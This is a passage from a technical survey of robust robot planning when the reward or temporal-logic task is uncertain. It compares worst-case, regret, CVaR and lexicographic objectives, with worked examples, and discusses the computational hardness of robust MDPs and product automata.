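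Robustness scores have units, unlike verdicts, and this causes a problem when a formula combines different quantities. The score d − f(s) has the same units as f, so a formula about distance gives a score in metres and a formula about temperature gives one in degrees. If one formula joins both with "and", the operator has to compare metres with degrees. Tumova and colleagues also mention temporal robustness, which measures, in units of time, how much delay or advance a run can tolerate.

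Even a change of units within one formula can reverse the robot's choice. If the condition about b in φ3 is written in centimetres and everything else stays in metres, the score of AB under φ3 drops from −1 to −100, its average from 0.6 to −19.2, and its CVaR from −0.6 to −79.8. Plan A's scores don't change, so A now beats AB on both average and CVaR. The robot would keep away from b, although neither the task nor the evidence has changed. To use graded scores across candidate formulas, someone has to decide how many metres of trespass under one formula are as bad as a metre of shortfall under another.

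## Putting the hypotheses on a common scale

To find a plan's worst case, a planner has to compare the plan's scores under different hypotheses. Those scores need a common zero and a common unit, and a reward function fixes neither. Adding 4 to every outcome's reward under one hypothesis, or doubling every reward, doesn't change how that hypothesis ranks plans, but it can change what a cautious robot does.

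### Where each reward has its zero

Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are equally likely, and the robot can take one of two actions. Action 1 scores 5 under R₁ and 1 under R₂. Action 2 scores 3 under R₁ and 2 under R₂. Under the worst-case rule, the robot picks action 2 because its lowest score is 2, while action 1's is 1.

If we now subtract 4 from both actions' scores under R₁, action 1 is still 2 points better under R₁, and R₂ is unchanged. But the worst scores are now 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, so the rule picks action 1. Averaging avoids this problem because the subtraction lowers both averages by 2, so action 1 stays half a point ahead.

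In an appendix on planning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how easily such shifts arise. A trajectory scores w·f(ξ), so adding a constant vector to the features changes the score by a different amount for each candidate w. The IRD posterior does not depend on that constant, as they prove, but the worst-case plan does. If an engineer happens to encode the features so that action 2 has all zeros, action 2 scores 0 under every candidate. The robot will then take it unless every sampled candidate prefers action 1. Encoding action 1 as zero has the opposite effect:

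| What counts as zero | Action 1 (R₁, R₂) | Action 2 (R₁, R₂) | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5, 1 | 3, 2 | Action 2 |
| Original scores, less 4 under R₁ | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | Action 1 |
| Action 1 | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | Action 1 |
| Action 2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | Action 2 |
| The best action under each reward | 0, −1 | −2, 0 | Action 1 |

Action 1 has the higher average in every row, by the same half point.

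Their remedy is to choose a reference point deliberately. The planner subtracts a number cᵢ from every score under the i-th candidate before looking for the worst one. They tried three versions:

- **The initial state.** Its features become zero, so staying put scores 0 under every candidate. A robot that is very unsure of the reward will tend to remain where it is.
- **The training feature counts.** Here cᵢ = wᵢ·f̃, the score of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training. The robot falls back on imitating that behaviour.
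- **The other available trajectories.** Here cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·f(ξ)) dξ, which makes wᵢ·f(ξ) − cᵢ the log-probability that an approximately optimal agent with reward wᵢ would take the trajectory ξ. A plan does well if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The logarithm in the last version acts as a smoothed maximum, so it gives nearly the same result as measuring from the best action. In the example, action 1 scores −0.13 and −1.31, and action 2 scores −2.13 and −0.31, so the robot takes action 1 whether or not we subtract 4 from R₁.

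In a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland, the training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps. Lava is new, but the robot can usually find a route much like the ones it took in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, standing still is a reasonable default on a lawn but not on a motorway.

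### The unit matters too, even for the average

When planning for the average reward, the choice of zero for each reward function doesn't affect which action is best, but the choice of unit can. If we multiply R₂ by 3, the original scores become 5 and 3 for action 1, and 3 and 6 for action 2. Action 2 now has the better average, 4.5 against 4, although R₂ ranks the actions in the same order as before.

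Rescaling a reward function does not change which policy is best, so Brown and colleagues set the unit by convention, scaling every sampled weight vector to length 1. This keeps any one sample from dominating because its numbers are large, but it also builds in an assumption about what people want. Someone who cares only about lava gets a weight of size 1 on lava, while someone who cares equally about four things, including lava, gets 0.5 on each, even if both people mind lava equally.

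### Measuring from the demonstrator

BROIL offers two objectives that differ only in the reference point. The absolute one scores a policy by its expected return ρ(π, R). The baseline-regret objective subtracts the return of the demonstrator:

ψ(π, R) = ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R).

The robot usually has a few demonstrated trajectories rather than the demonstrator's whole policy, so Brown and colleagues average the trajectories' discounted feature counts and score that average under each sampled reward. This is close to the training-feature-count version of IRD, except that it uses a person's behaviour instead of the behaviour that the proxy produced.

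Brown and colleagues compare the objectives in a small grid with an exit in the bottom right corner and red and white cells whose rewards are unknown to the robot. A single demonstration stays on white cells and heads for the exit, which suggests that white is better than red and that leaving is good. But it doesn't directly show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red. They draw 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set α = 0.95.

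When λ = 0, only the tail counts, and the absolute objective sends the robot through a red cell while the baseline-regret objective avoids red completely. As λ rises, the baseline-regret policy becomes more likely to take the shortcut, and at λ = 1 the optimal policy takes it. The baseline has no influence at λ = 1, because subtracting a constant under each reward shifts every policy's average by the same amount.

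It may seem odd that the cautious absolute policy walks onto a cell of unknown cost. A simplified version with two hypotheses and no discounting shows why. Suppose the long way round crosses six white cells, the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, and the demonstrator, who started somewhere else, crossed five white cells:

| | White −3, red −4 | White −1, red −9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
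| Long way round | −18 | −6 | −18 |
| Shortcut | −10 | −11 | −11 |
| Demonstrator | −15 | −5 | |
| Long way, relative to the demonstrator | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Shortcut, relative to the demonstrator | +5 | −6 | −6 |

On the absolute scale, the worst hypothesis for the long route is that every cell carries a large penalty, and the best response is to leave quickly. The demonstrator's return would also be low under that hypothesis, so subtracting it removes most of the loss. The remaining concern is hypotheses in which red is much worse than white, because the demonstrator never stepped on red.

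Brown and colleagues cite earlier work showing that regret is the more suitable objective when a good baseline policy is available. But under a hypothesis in which the demonstrator did badly, almost any policy looks like an improvement on the demonstrator, so the hypothesis drops out of the tail even if the robot could have done far better. Measuring from the best achievable return avoids this, but requires solving a planning problem for every sampled reward.

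A baseline also works badly without a posterior. Brown and colleagues tested LPAL, an older method that plans against the worst reward of limited size, however poorly that reward fits the demonstration. In their version, the worst-case reward can penalize deviations from the demonstrator's feature counts in either direction, so the robot tries to match those counts exactly. The robot avoided red but moved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly.

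### What a scale from 0 to 1 leaves out

Temporal goals are easier to compare than rewards in one respect, because a formula has no arbitrary zero point. F a is either true or false of a run, so you can't shift it by a constant as you can a reward. Shah and colleagues use −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, but they do so for every formula, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Rewriting a formula in an equivalent form doesn't change the result either.

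But the scale from 0 to 1 is also a conventional choice of unit, just as scaling weight vectors to length 1 is. It gives every candidate equal stakes, so failing the formula about the heirloom rug counts as no worse than failing one about which napkin goes on the left.

Equal stakes make some sense when the formulas come from different people. Shah and colleagues mention two culinary experts with strong but differing opinions about setting a table. If each expert could state how much was at stake, each would have a reason to exaggerate, and a fixed scale gives neither an advantage. When the formulas are guesses about what one person wants, this justification does not apply, and equal stakes are just an assumption.

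The scale also ignores how hard a formula is to satisfy. This does no harm if the strict formulas imply the lenient ones. In one of their illustrations, the likeliest formula is the least restrictive, and both expected satisfaction and maximum coverage lead the robot to satisfy the most restrictive, which takes care of the others. The trouble starts when lenient and strict candidates pull apart. Suppose G ¬b has probability 0.6 and F a ∧ F b has 0.4. Doing nothing at all satisfies G ¬b, so a robot that stays at home scores 0.6, and one that visits both places scores 0.4. (Inference from demonstrations works against this to some extent, since the likelihoods favour restrictive formulas that the demonstrator nonetheless satisfied.)

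A formula that is hard to satisfy distorts the worst case in the other direction. Suppose a delivery robot has two candidate formulas. One requires it to arrive before a gate closes, which any plan achieves with probability at most 0.3. The other requires only that the parcel arrive undamaged, which a careful plan achieves with probability 0.9. Driving fast gives a 0.3 chance of reaching the gate in time and a 0.4 chance of an undamaged parcel, while driving carefully gives 0.25 and 0.9. The gate formula has the lower probability under both plans, so the worst-case rule compares 0.3 with 0.25 and chooses to drive fast. This raises the chance of reaching the gate in time by only 0.05 but lowers the chance of an undamaged parcel from 0.9 to 0.4.

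### When every plan has a worst case of 0

The most difficult formula is one that no plan can satisfy. Suppose we return to the example with two places, leave out φ3, and add a candidate F c with probability 0.01, where c is unreachable behind a wall. Plan AB satisfies every candidate that can be satisfied, but its worst case is still 0, the same as for plan A and for staying at the start. A single impossible candidate, however improbable, therefore prevents the worst-case rule from distinguishing between these plans.

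Minimizing the largest regret, instead of maximizing the lowest score, repairs this:

minimize over π of max over i of [ max over π′ of Sᵢ(π′) − Sᵢ(π) ],

where Sᵢ(π) is the probability that π satisfies the i-th formula. The best achievable score for F c is 0, so no plan loses anything there. AB has no shortfall under any candidate and wins. The parcel robot benefits as well. Driving fast has a shortfall of 0.5 under the lenient formula, driving carefully has one of 0.05 under the strict one, and so the robot drives carefully.

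The repair can go too far, because an impossible formula adds no regret whatever the robot does. If the person wanted both a and c, the formula F a ∧ F c is unsatisfiable because F c is, so the robot has zero regret under it even if it stays at home. Yet most people who asked for both would still like a. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) describes two earlier approaches that preserve part of such a goal. One revises the formula into a satisfiable one at the lowest possible cost. The other first maximizes the probability of completing the task, then the probability of making progress towards completion, and only then minimizes the expected cost.

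Using regret doesn't resolve a conflict between candidates. With φ3 back in the posterior and F c gone, A and AB tie again, each with a largest shortfall of 1. Staying at the start ties with them too, since it falls short by 1 under all three candidates. Under this measure, the robot therefore has no reason even to go to a, which every candidate requires. Tossing a coin between A and AB would lower the largest shortfall to 0.5, but with the drawbacks of a coin toss for a single run.

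One way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst shortfalls, then the third-worst, and so on. With scores of 0 and 1, this is equivalent to minimizing the number of failed formulas, which is maximum coverage. It rules out staying at the start but leaves A and AB tied.

BROIL's baseline does settle the conflict. Suppose the demonstrator could have gone to either place but visited only a, and φ2 keeps some probability because demonstrators make mistakes. Relative to the demonstrator, plan A scores 0 under all three formulas, while AB gains 1 under φ2 and loses 1 under φ3, so A has the better worst case. If the demonstrator had also visited b, AB would have had the better worst case. In both cases the robot does what the demonstrator did, which is sensible if the demonstrator knew the task. But the demonstration has already shaped the posterior, so the planner is relying on it twice.

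### Stating what a failure costs

Another option is to state how much each failure matters. Let sᵢ be the loss from failing the i-th formula if it is the right one, with success counting as 0. The expected loss of a plan is the sum of P(φᵢ)·sᵢ over the formulas it fails. In the two-place example, the expected loss is 0.3·s₂ for A and 0.2·s₃ for AB. Avoiding b has the lower expected loss if wrongly entering it is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly leaving it out.

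Unequal stakes also give CVaR something to do again. Let s₂ be 1 and s₃ be 1.2:

| Plan | Score under φ2 (0.3) | Score under φ3 (0.2) | Average | CVaR at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: visit a only | −1 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
| AB: visit a, then b | 0 | −1.2 | −0.24 | −1.2 |

AB is better on average, but A is better in the tail. The two measures cannot disagree in this way about fixed plans when all failures are equal. The choice of zero point matters here too. If failure counted as 0 and success as sᵢ, both plans would have a CVaR of 0, which would again give no information about b. When stakes are included, a cautious planner should measure losses relative to success, or to the best achievable result if success is impossible.

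Roboticists have long studied this kind of weighting under the name minimum-violation planning. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, consider a robot with several LTL formulas to satisfy at once. For example, a car should reach its destination, stay in its lane and hit nothing, but it has to leave the lane to pass a parked car. The user assigns each formula a reward, and the planner finds the run whose satisfied formulas have the largest total reward.

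The total has the same form as expected satisfaction in PUnS, with rewards in place of probabilities. Suppose a run satisfies only one of "reach the destination" and "stay in lane". If both are requirements with a reward of 0.5 each, the user gets part of what she wanted. If they are rival guesses about what she wanted, with a probability of 0.5 each, she gets either everything or nothing. A planner for uncertain formulas needs both a reward and a probability for each formula, and multiplies them.

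People often find it easier to rank requirements than to put numbers on them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a strict ranking, in which no improvement on a lower requirement can justify worsening a higher one. Its method rounds the violations to discrete levels and packs them into a single number by bit-shifting, so that an ordinary optimizer can handle them. For example, if two violations each have eight levels, from 0 to 7, a planner can minimize 8 times the more important violation plus the other, so that one level of the more important violation outweighs all seven of the other. A ranking also removes the need to convert metres into degrees, because the planner never trades one for the other.

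A strict ranking is too strong for rival hypotheses. If avoiding b ranks above visiting b, the robot will avoid b even when φ3 has a probability of one in a thousand, because no lower-ranked goal can outweigh a higher-ranked one.

Li and colleagues let the user combine fallbacks with rankings. An "ordered disjunction" of two goals in their language means the first if possible, and otherwise at least the second. The planner turns the user's order into a dissatisfaction score. With n acceptable options, a plan that achieves the k-th best scores k/(n+1), and a plan that achieves none of them scores 1. For "visit both places, or failing that visit a", plan AB visits both and scores 1/3, plan A visits only a and scores 2/3, and staying at the start scores 1. The planner minimizes the expected score, much as PUnS maximizes an average.

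Averaging gives these numbers a meaning that the user may not have intended. By this score, a certain visit to a is as good as an even chance of visiting both places or neither. If the user adds one more fallback at the bottom of the list, the scores become 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, and the gamble now needs a two-in-three chance of success to match plan A, even though the user's opinion of the original two options has not changed. The acceptable level of risk depends on the length of the list here because the order alone does not determine it.

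### Rules with their own measures of risk

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) combines priorities with explicit tolerances for risk. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by importance, each with its own measure of how badly a run violates it. Two rules can rank equally, or be unranked relative to each other, as with the safety of property and the safety of animals. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule.

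Before the run, the violations are uncertain. Each rule r therefore gets a risk measure ρᵣ, such as the mean, the worst case, VaR or CVaR, and a threshold γᵣ. A planned trajectory τ counts as violating the rule by

max( ρᵣ(τ) − γᵣ, 0 ).

All values below the threshold are equally acceptable. Without thresholds, the top rule would determine almost every choice between trajectories, since two of them rarely have exactly the same risk of a collision.

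In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks first and keeping to the lane second. Helping traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, with no ranking between them. The violation of the collision rule is the square of the speed at impact:

| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Violation if one occurs | Expected violation | Other violations |
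|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | none |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | flow 1.77 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | flow 15, comfort 12.25 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | 0 | lane 1 |

Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that they can cross. Each of the four trajectories is best under some setting. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should keep going. If only a smaller chance is acceptable, it should brake, or move over if the lane rule allows a metre of deviation. If the car is judged on the worst case with a threshold between 175 and 225, and leaving the lane is not allowed, it should slow gently. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in general, and cites preference data in which people disagree about how to drive.

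In this example, the rules are known and the uncertainty is about pedestrians. The construction would also work for uncertainty about the task if the rules described kinds of mistake instead of candidate formulas. For example, "do not enter a forbidden place" could rank above "do not leave a required visit undone". In the two-place example, AB enters a forbidden place with probability 0.2, and A omits a required visit with probability 0.3. If the risk measure is the mean, the robot chooses A when the threshold for forbidden places is below 0.2, and AB otherwise. The choice therefore depends on both priority and probability, and staying at the start is worse than A under either threshold. This division suits the formulas that PUnS accepts, since each consists of a safe part and a co-safe part.

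### Who supplies the stakes

The demonstrations cannot supply these numbers, at least as the methods for learning formulas use them. A run that respects G ¬b is evidence that the rule exists, but not of how much anyone would mind if the robot broke it. A posterior over rewards at least contains magnitudes, although they depend partly on the prior and the choice of unit. A posterior over formulas contains only probabilities, so someone has to specify how much each violation matters. In the work of Tůmová and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, the user does this. Wongpiromsarn envisions a regulator who writes the rulebook and a system designer who adds the risk measures and thresholds.

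PUnS consults none of these people and sets all the stakes equal, which is itself an assumption about how they compare. Asking someone for a better answer can take little effort. In the two-place example, the robot can minimize the expected loss without exact values for s₂ and s₃ if someone tells it whether entering b against the person's wishes is more than one and a half times as bad as failing to go there when asked.

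## Computing a robust policy: robust Markov decision processes and product automata

Once the candidates' scores are on the same scale, the robot still has to find the best policy. How hard this is depends on whether the robot is uncertain about its surroundings or its task, and on whether the worst case is fixed for the whole run or can differ from state to state.

### Robust MDPs and rectangularity

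An ordinary MDP has one transition function. A robust MDP has a set of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. Suilen and colleagues explain planning in a robust MDP as a game in which the agent chooses a policy π and an adversary chooses the transition function P from the set U that is worst for that policy. The robust policy has the best worst case:

maximize over π of min over P in U of ρ(π, P),

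where ρ(π, P) is the expected return.

Suppose a delivery robot has one worn wheel, but nobody knows which. Half of its turns toward the worn side fail, and all its turns toward the other side succeed. A route with one left turn and one right turn therefore succeeds with probability 0.5, whichever wheel is worn. But if the adversary can choose which wheel is worn separately at each turn, the probability falls to 0.25, as if both wheels were worn.

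Rectangularity is the assumption that gives the adversary this freedom. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if the possible probabilities for each state-action pair don't depend on those for any other pair. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, allows dependence between actions in the same state but not between states. Neither version holds for the worn wheel, because it affects turns in different places and so makes the probabilities in different states depend on each other.

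Rectangularity makes planning tractable because the worst case breaks up into small separate problems. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for MDPs, repeatedly computes the value of each state from the values of its successors. The robust version adds a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over P(s, a) of Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ].

If each transition probability has its own interval, the planner can find the minimum with little more than a sort. It ranks the successor states by value and gives the worst ones as much probability as the intervals allow. If one worn wheel affects both turns, the adversary's choice at the left turn also determines what happens at the right turn, so the planner can't minimize at each turn separately.

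Suilen and colleagues summarize the consequences for discounted rewards and an adversary who chooses once. If the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, computing the worst case of a given policy takes polynomial time. Without rectangularity, this computation is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to be randomized and depend on history.

### Why uncertain rewards are easier

Rectangular sets can make a planner too cautious because they let every unknown take its worst value at once. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) let the adversary change the parameters of at most D states from their estimates. If 100 states each deviate independently with probability 0.05, the paper's bound implies that at most 11 deviate, with at least 95% probability. The planner can then guard against 11 deviations instead of 100.

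If the adversary has to fix these changes in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. Mannor and colleagues prove that this holds even when each state's parameters can vary only along a line segment. They also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain and each state's uncertainty set is easy to optimize over.

The difference comes from the occupancies in BROIL's linear program, which count how often a policy takes each action in each state and depend on the transition probabilities but not on the rewards. A robot that follows the same policy still crosses the same grass if the reward for grass changes, but it may never reach the second corner if the chance of slipping at the first changes. When only the rewards are unknown, the return is a sum of unknown rewards, each multiplied by a known occupancy, whereas unknown transition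 probabilities multiply each other, as they did for the two turns in 0.5 × 0.5.

This is why BROIL doesn't need rectangularity. The same approach doesn't work when the transitions are uncertain. Suilen and colleagues note that for a robust MDP, the natural analogue of the linear program is non-convex, even with rectangularity.

### Why percentiles are hard to optimize

Some cautious objectives are hard to optimize even when only the reward is uncertain. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) look for the policy that maximizes the return y it achieves with probability at least 1−δ over the uncertain model. This objective is VaR at α = 1−δ. They credit Erick Delage and Shie Mannor with proving that optimizing it is NP-hard, and Brown and colleagues cite the same work for the case of uncertain rewards.

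A planner that optimizes a percentile has to choose which hypotheses to ignore. With 100 equally weighted reward samples and δ = 0.1, it can ignore any 10 and maximize the worst return among the other 90. Each choice of 10 gives a linear program, but there are about 17 trillion choices. The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for finding the best choice in general. Optimizing CVaR doesn't involve this choice because every hypothesis in the tail counts towards the average.

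Behzadian and colleagues consider uncertainty about transitions and use a rectangular robust MDP as an approximation. They build an uncertainty set that contains the true transition function with probability at least 1−δ, so a policy's worst return over the set is a lower bound on its true return with at least that probability.

The guarantee depends on the shape of the set. In one example, a single action leads to one of three outcomes worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and only the probabilities are uncertain. The average return is about 0.19. At 80% confidence, a standard set guarantees a return of −0.06, while a set with about the same volume guarantees 0.16 because it is narrower in the direction that affects the return.

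With formulas, the planner doesn't have to choose which hypotheses to ignore if we judge the robot by the result of a single run. VaR then depends only on whether the total probability of success reaches α. The planner can therefore maximize expected satisfaction and check whether the maximum reaches α. Once it has the product, this maximization is an ordinary MDP problem. The planner does have to choose which hypotheses to ignore if we instead take a percentile of the formulas' separate probabilities of satisfaction.

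### IRD's worst case at each step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a version of the worst-case rule that takes the minimum separately at each step:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σ_t min over i of wᵢ·f(s_t),

where f(s_t) lists the features of the state at step t. This is rectangularity applied to rewards. The adversary can use one candidate to penalize lava and another to penalize marsh, even if no candidate penalizes both. That is why the route across one cell of each scored −20 under this rule and −10 under the trajectory-wide one.

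This pessimism makes planning easy. The planner finds the lowest reward that any candidate gives each cell, then solves an ordinary MDP with those rewards. The resulting score is a lower bound on the worst case when one candidate applies to the whole trajectory, because the adversary could choose the same candidate at every step.

In the preliminary comparison on Lavaland, the per-step rule was substantially more robust, and the choice of rule made a bigger overall difference than the choice of reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran the comparison to find the best planner before the full experiment, so their main results presumably use the per-step rule.

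They suspect that the advantage comes from representing the posterior with a limited number of samples. Under the per-step rule, each terrain type needs only one sample that captures its worst case, whereas under the trajectory-wide rule a single sample has to capture the worst case for every type at once. Otherwise, a candidate that penalizes lava might offset this with an unreasonably high reward for marsh, and a route over both would look acceptable.

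Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample has an independent 10% chance of penalizing each one heavily. With 50 samples, there is about a 98% chance that every terrain is penalized in at least one sample, but only about a 5% chance that some sample penalizes all three. The per-step rule would then guard against a combination that the posterior allows but that probably appears in none of the samples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and don't report a test of it. One could check whether the gap closes as the number of samples grows.

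### When the adversary can change the formula

The per-step rule has no direct equivalent for formulas, because a formula has no truth value for a single step of a run. In the PUnS product MDP, only the final states show which formulas a run has satisfied. The nearest equivalent is an adversary who can choose a different formula at each final state.

If a run has failed any candidate formula in the posterior, this adversary picks that formula and the run scores 0. The robot therefore scores 1 only if it has satisfied every candidate, so the worst case is the probability of satisfying φ1 ∧ φ2 ∧ φ3 in a single run. If the adversary has to choose the formula before the run, the worst case is the lowest of the three formulas' separate probabilities of being satisfied.

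In the two-place example, the two adversaries give the same result for a fixed plan, since the plan always ends in the same final state. The results differ when the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between plans A and AB. If the adversary must fix the formula in advance, the worst-case probability of success is 0.5, because φ2 and φ3 are each satisfied half the time. If it can choose the formula at each final state, it picks φ2 after A and φ3 after AB, and the worst-case probability is 0.

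The adversary gains by seeing how the coin landed. Suilen and colleagues give an example of the same effect in a robust MDP with an s-rectangular set, where the agent's expected reward is 75 if the adversary chooses without knowing the agent's last action and 55 if it knows.

For a single task done for one person, 0 fairly describes the coin's worst case and agrees with the CVaR of the realized result. An adversary who can change the formula might also be appropriate when the person may actually change their mind during the run.

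But the same adversary is too pessimistic when the robot repeats a task with a fixed goal, because it implies that every run with the coin could fail, rather than about half.

It can be too pessimistic even for a single run if different accidents violate different formulas. Suppose ten candidate formulas each forbid breaking a different ornament, and the robot breaks exactly one of the ten in half of its runs, with each ornament equally likely. The robot then satisfies each formula with probability 0.95. An adversary that chooses the formula after the accident reduces this to 0.5, because it can always pick the formula that forbids breaking that ornament.

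The protection that IRD got from the per-step rule is also less necessary with formulas. In the template of Shah and colleagues, each formula is a conjunction of clauses, so a run satisfies every sampled formula exactly when it satisfies every clause that appears in any of them. In a deterministic environment, the worst-case rule therefore rejects a fixed plan that crosses lava if even one sample forbids lava, and no sample has to contain all the prohibitions.

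### BROIL's linear program on the product MDP

On the product MDP, uncertainty about the formula becomes uncertainty about the reward. The candidate formulas share the same states and transitions and differ only in which final states count as success. This suggests running BROIL's linear program on the product, with each formula's probability of satisfaction in place of a return. The combination below is derived from BROIL and multi-objective model checking and does not describe a published system.

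Let u(x, a) be the occupancies, where x is now a state of the product. Give the robot an action that ends the run, after which nothing changes, so that any unfinished "eventually" has failed and any unbroken "always" has succeeded. The probability of satisfying φᵢ is the total flow into the final states where φᵢ holds:

pᵢ(u) = Σ_{e satisfying φᵢ} Σ_{x,a} P(e | x, a) u(x, a).

Every pᵢ is linear in the occupancies, as the returns were. With P(φᵢ) as the posterior probability of φᵢ, the program becomes

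maximize λ Σ P(φᵢ) pᵢ(u) + (1−λ)( σ − Σ P(φᵢ) zᵢ / (1−α) )

over u, z and σ, subject to the flow equations, u ≥ 0, zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ ≥ σ − pᵢ(u).

BROIL's flow equations discount later visits, and that discount has to be removed here. With γ = 0.95, a formula satisfied after 20 steps would count as only 0.36 of a success. Without discounting, pᵢ is a true probability, but occupancies can be infinite if the robot wanders forever. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska et al., 2008) addresses the same problem by preprocessing the MDP so that the flow equations have a finite solution.

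Their work supports the central step of the derivation. Given several LTL formulas and a required probability for each, their algorithm decides whether some policy meets all the requirements, and produces one if it exists. It reduces the formulas to goals of reaching certain states, then solves the resulting problem by linear programming. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. The policy may need both randomization and memory, but a randomized memoryless policy is enough when the only goals are to reach states. On the product MDP, the state provides the memory.

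For the two-place example, the program only has to set the probabilities of ending with A, with AB or at the start. With λ = 0 and α = 0.75, the solution is the fair coin. For α below 0.6, the solution is AB with certainty, because the tail then includes enough of φ2 for AB to do better than any mixture.

Caution can also favour a different action without any coin. Etessami and colleagues describe an MDP with two goals and three actions. One action reaches only the first goal, with probability 0.6, another reaches only the second, with probability 0.8, and the third reaches both with probability 0.5. If we treat the goals as rival formulas with posterior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the results are:

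| Action | First goal (0.3) | Second goal (0.7) | Expected satisfaction | CVaR at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First goal only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Second goal only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Both goals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second action has the highest expected satisfaction, but it is certain to fail if the first formula is the right one. The linear program with λ = 0 selects the third action, which lowers expected satisfaction by 0.06 but gives each formula an even chance of being satisfied. The second action is still better for a single run judged by its result.

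The program can also include the adjustments from the previous section. If failing φᵢ carries a penalty sᵢ, we replace pᵢ with −sᵢ(1−pᵢ), which is still linear. For regret, we subtract each formula's best achievable probability, which the planner finds by solving one ordinary planning problem per formula. With penalties of 1 for φ2 and 1.2 for φ3, λ = 0 and α = 0.9, the robot visits b with probability 5/11 instead of 1/2.

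Only the cautious part of this program goes beyond older work in model checking. Etessami and colleagues note that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis had already shown how to efficiently optimize a positive weighted sum of the probabilities of several such properties. If the weights are the posterior probabilities, this sum is the expected satisfaction.

The program also doesn't need the whole trade-off curve between the formulas, because a fixed λ and α require only one point on it. Etessami and colleagues prove that even with two goals, the number of corners on this curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states.

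*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents MOPMC, a tool for such problems that runs on graphics processors and optimizes "soft" objectives while guaranteeing "hard" ones. In the paper's tests, MOPMC scaled better than the established model checkers Storm and PRISM, both with model size and with the number of objectives. A planner for uncertain formulas might treat a minimum expected satisfaction as a hard objective and the probability of satisfying each formula as a soft one.

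### The cost of remembering every formula

A bound that is polynomial in the size of the MDP is less reassuring when the MDP is the product. In the dinner-table task, the product for 25 formulas had 774,400 states. With a choice of eight pieces to place next, the linear program could have about 6.2 million occupancy variables. If the 25 hypotheses had been reward functions on the environment's own 256 states, it would have had 2,048, plus 25 shortfall variables and σ.

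Fewer than 774,400 situations can arise, because both parts of the product record which pieces are on the table. For instance, the bowl cannot be in place while the part that tracks the formulas still records it as missing. Even so, each new formula can require the robot to remember something new about its past, whereas a new reward function only assigns different numbers to states the robot already distinguishes.

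In the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the number of candidate formulas. If each of n candidates requires a visit to a different place, the automaton has to record which places the robot has visited, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. Ten places give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Formulas that share most of their clauses enlarge the automaton much less, which is presumably why 25 formulas about the same eight pieces remained manageable.

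A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth altogether. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* that deciding whether a robot can reach n sets of targets with given probabilities takes polynomial time if each target is a sink, a state the robot can't leave. But if the robot can move on after reaching a target, deciding whether it can reach all n sets with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be at least as hard as NP-complete. Intuitively, they explain, the robot has to remember which targets it has already seen.

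This hardness applies even to a robot that isn't cautious. If each target has its own candidate formula and the formulas have equal posterior probability, the robot's expected satisfaction is 1 exactly when it reaches every target with probability 1. Maximizing expected satisfaction is therefore at least as hard as the problem Berthon and colleagues describe. Once the planner has built the product, CVaR adds only one variable per formula and a threshold.

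Dropping unlikely formulas reduces the computation considerably. With the four formulas that PUnS kept at δ = 0.1, the product had at most 114,944 states, about a seventh as many. But a cautious planner depends on the discarded formulas, such as the prohibition with probability 0.05. A planner could instead merge formulas that share most of their clauses, or drop a formula only if some remaining formula implies it. The second option protects the worst case, since any run that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the one it implies. However, the dropped formula's probability still matters for an average or a CVaR.

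### A known formula in an uncertain world

Most robust planning with temporal logic addresses the reverse problem, in which the robot knows the formula but not the transition probabilities. In *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský (2022) allow each transition probability to lie anywhere in an interval. The goals they handle include everything LTL can express. They turn the problem into a game between the robot and an adversary who chooses the probabilities, and compute the highest probability of success that the robot can guarantee.

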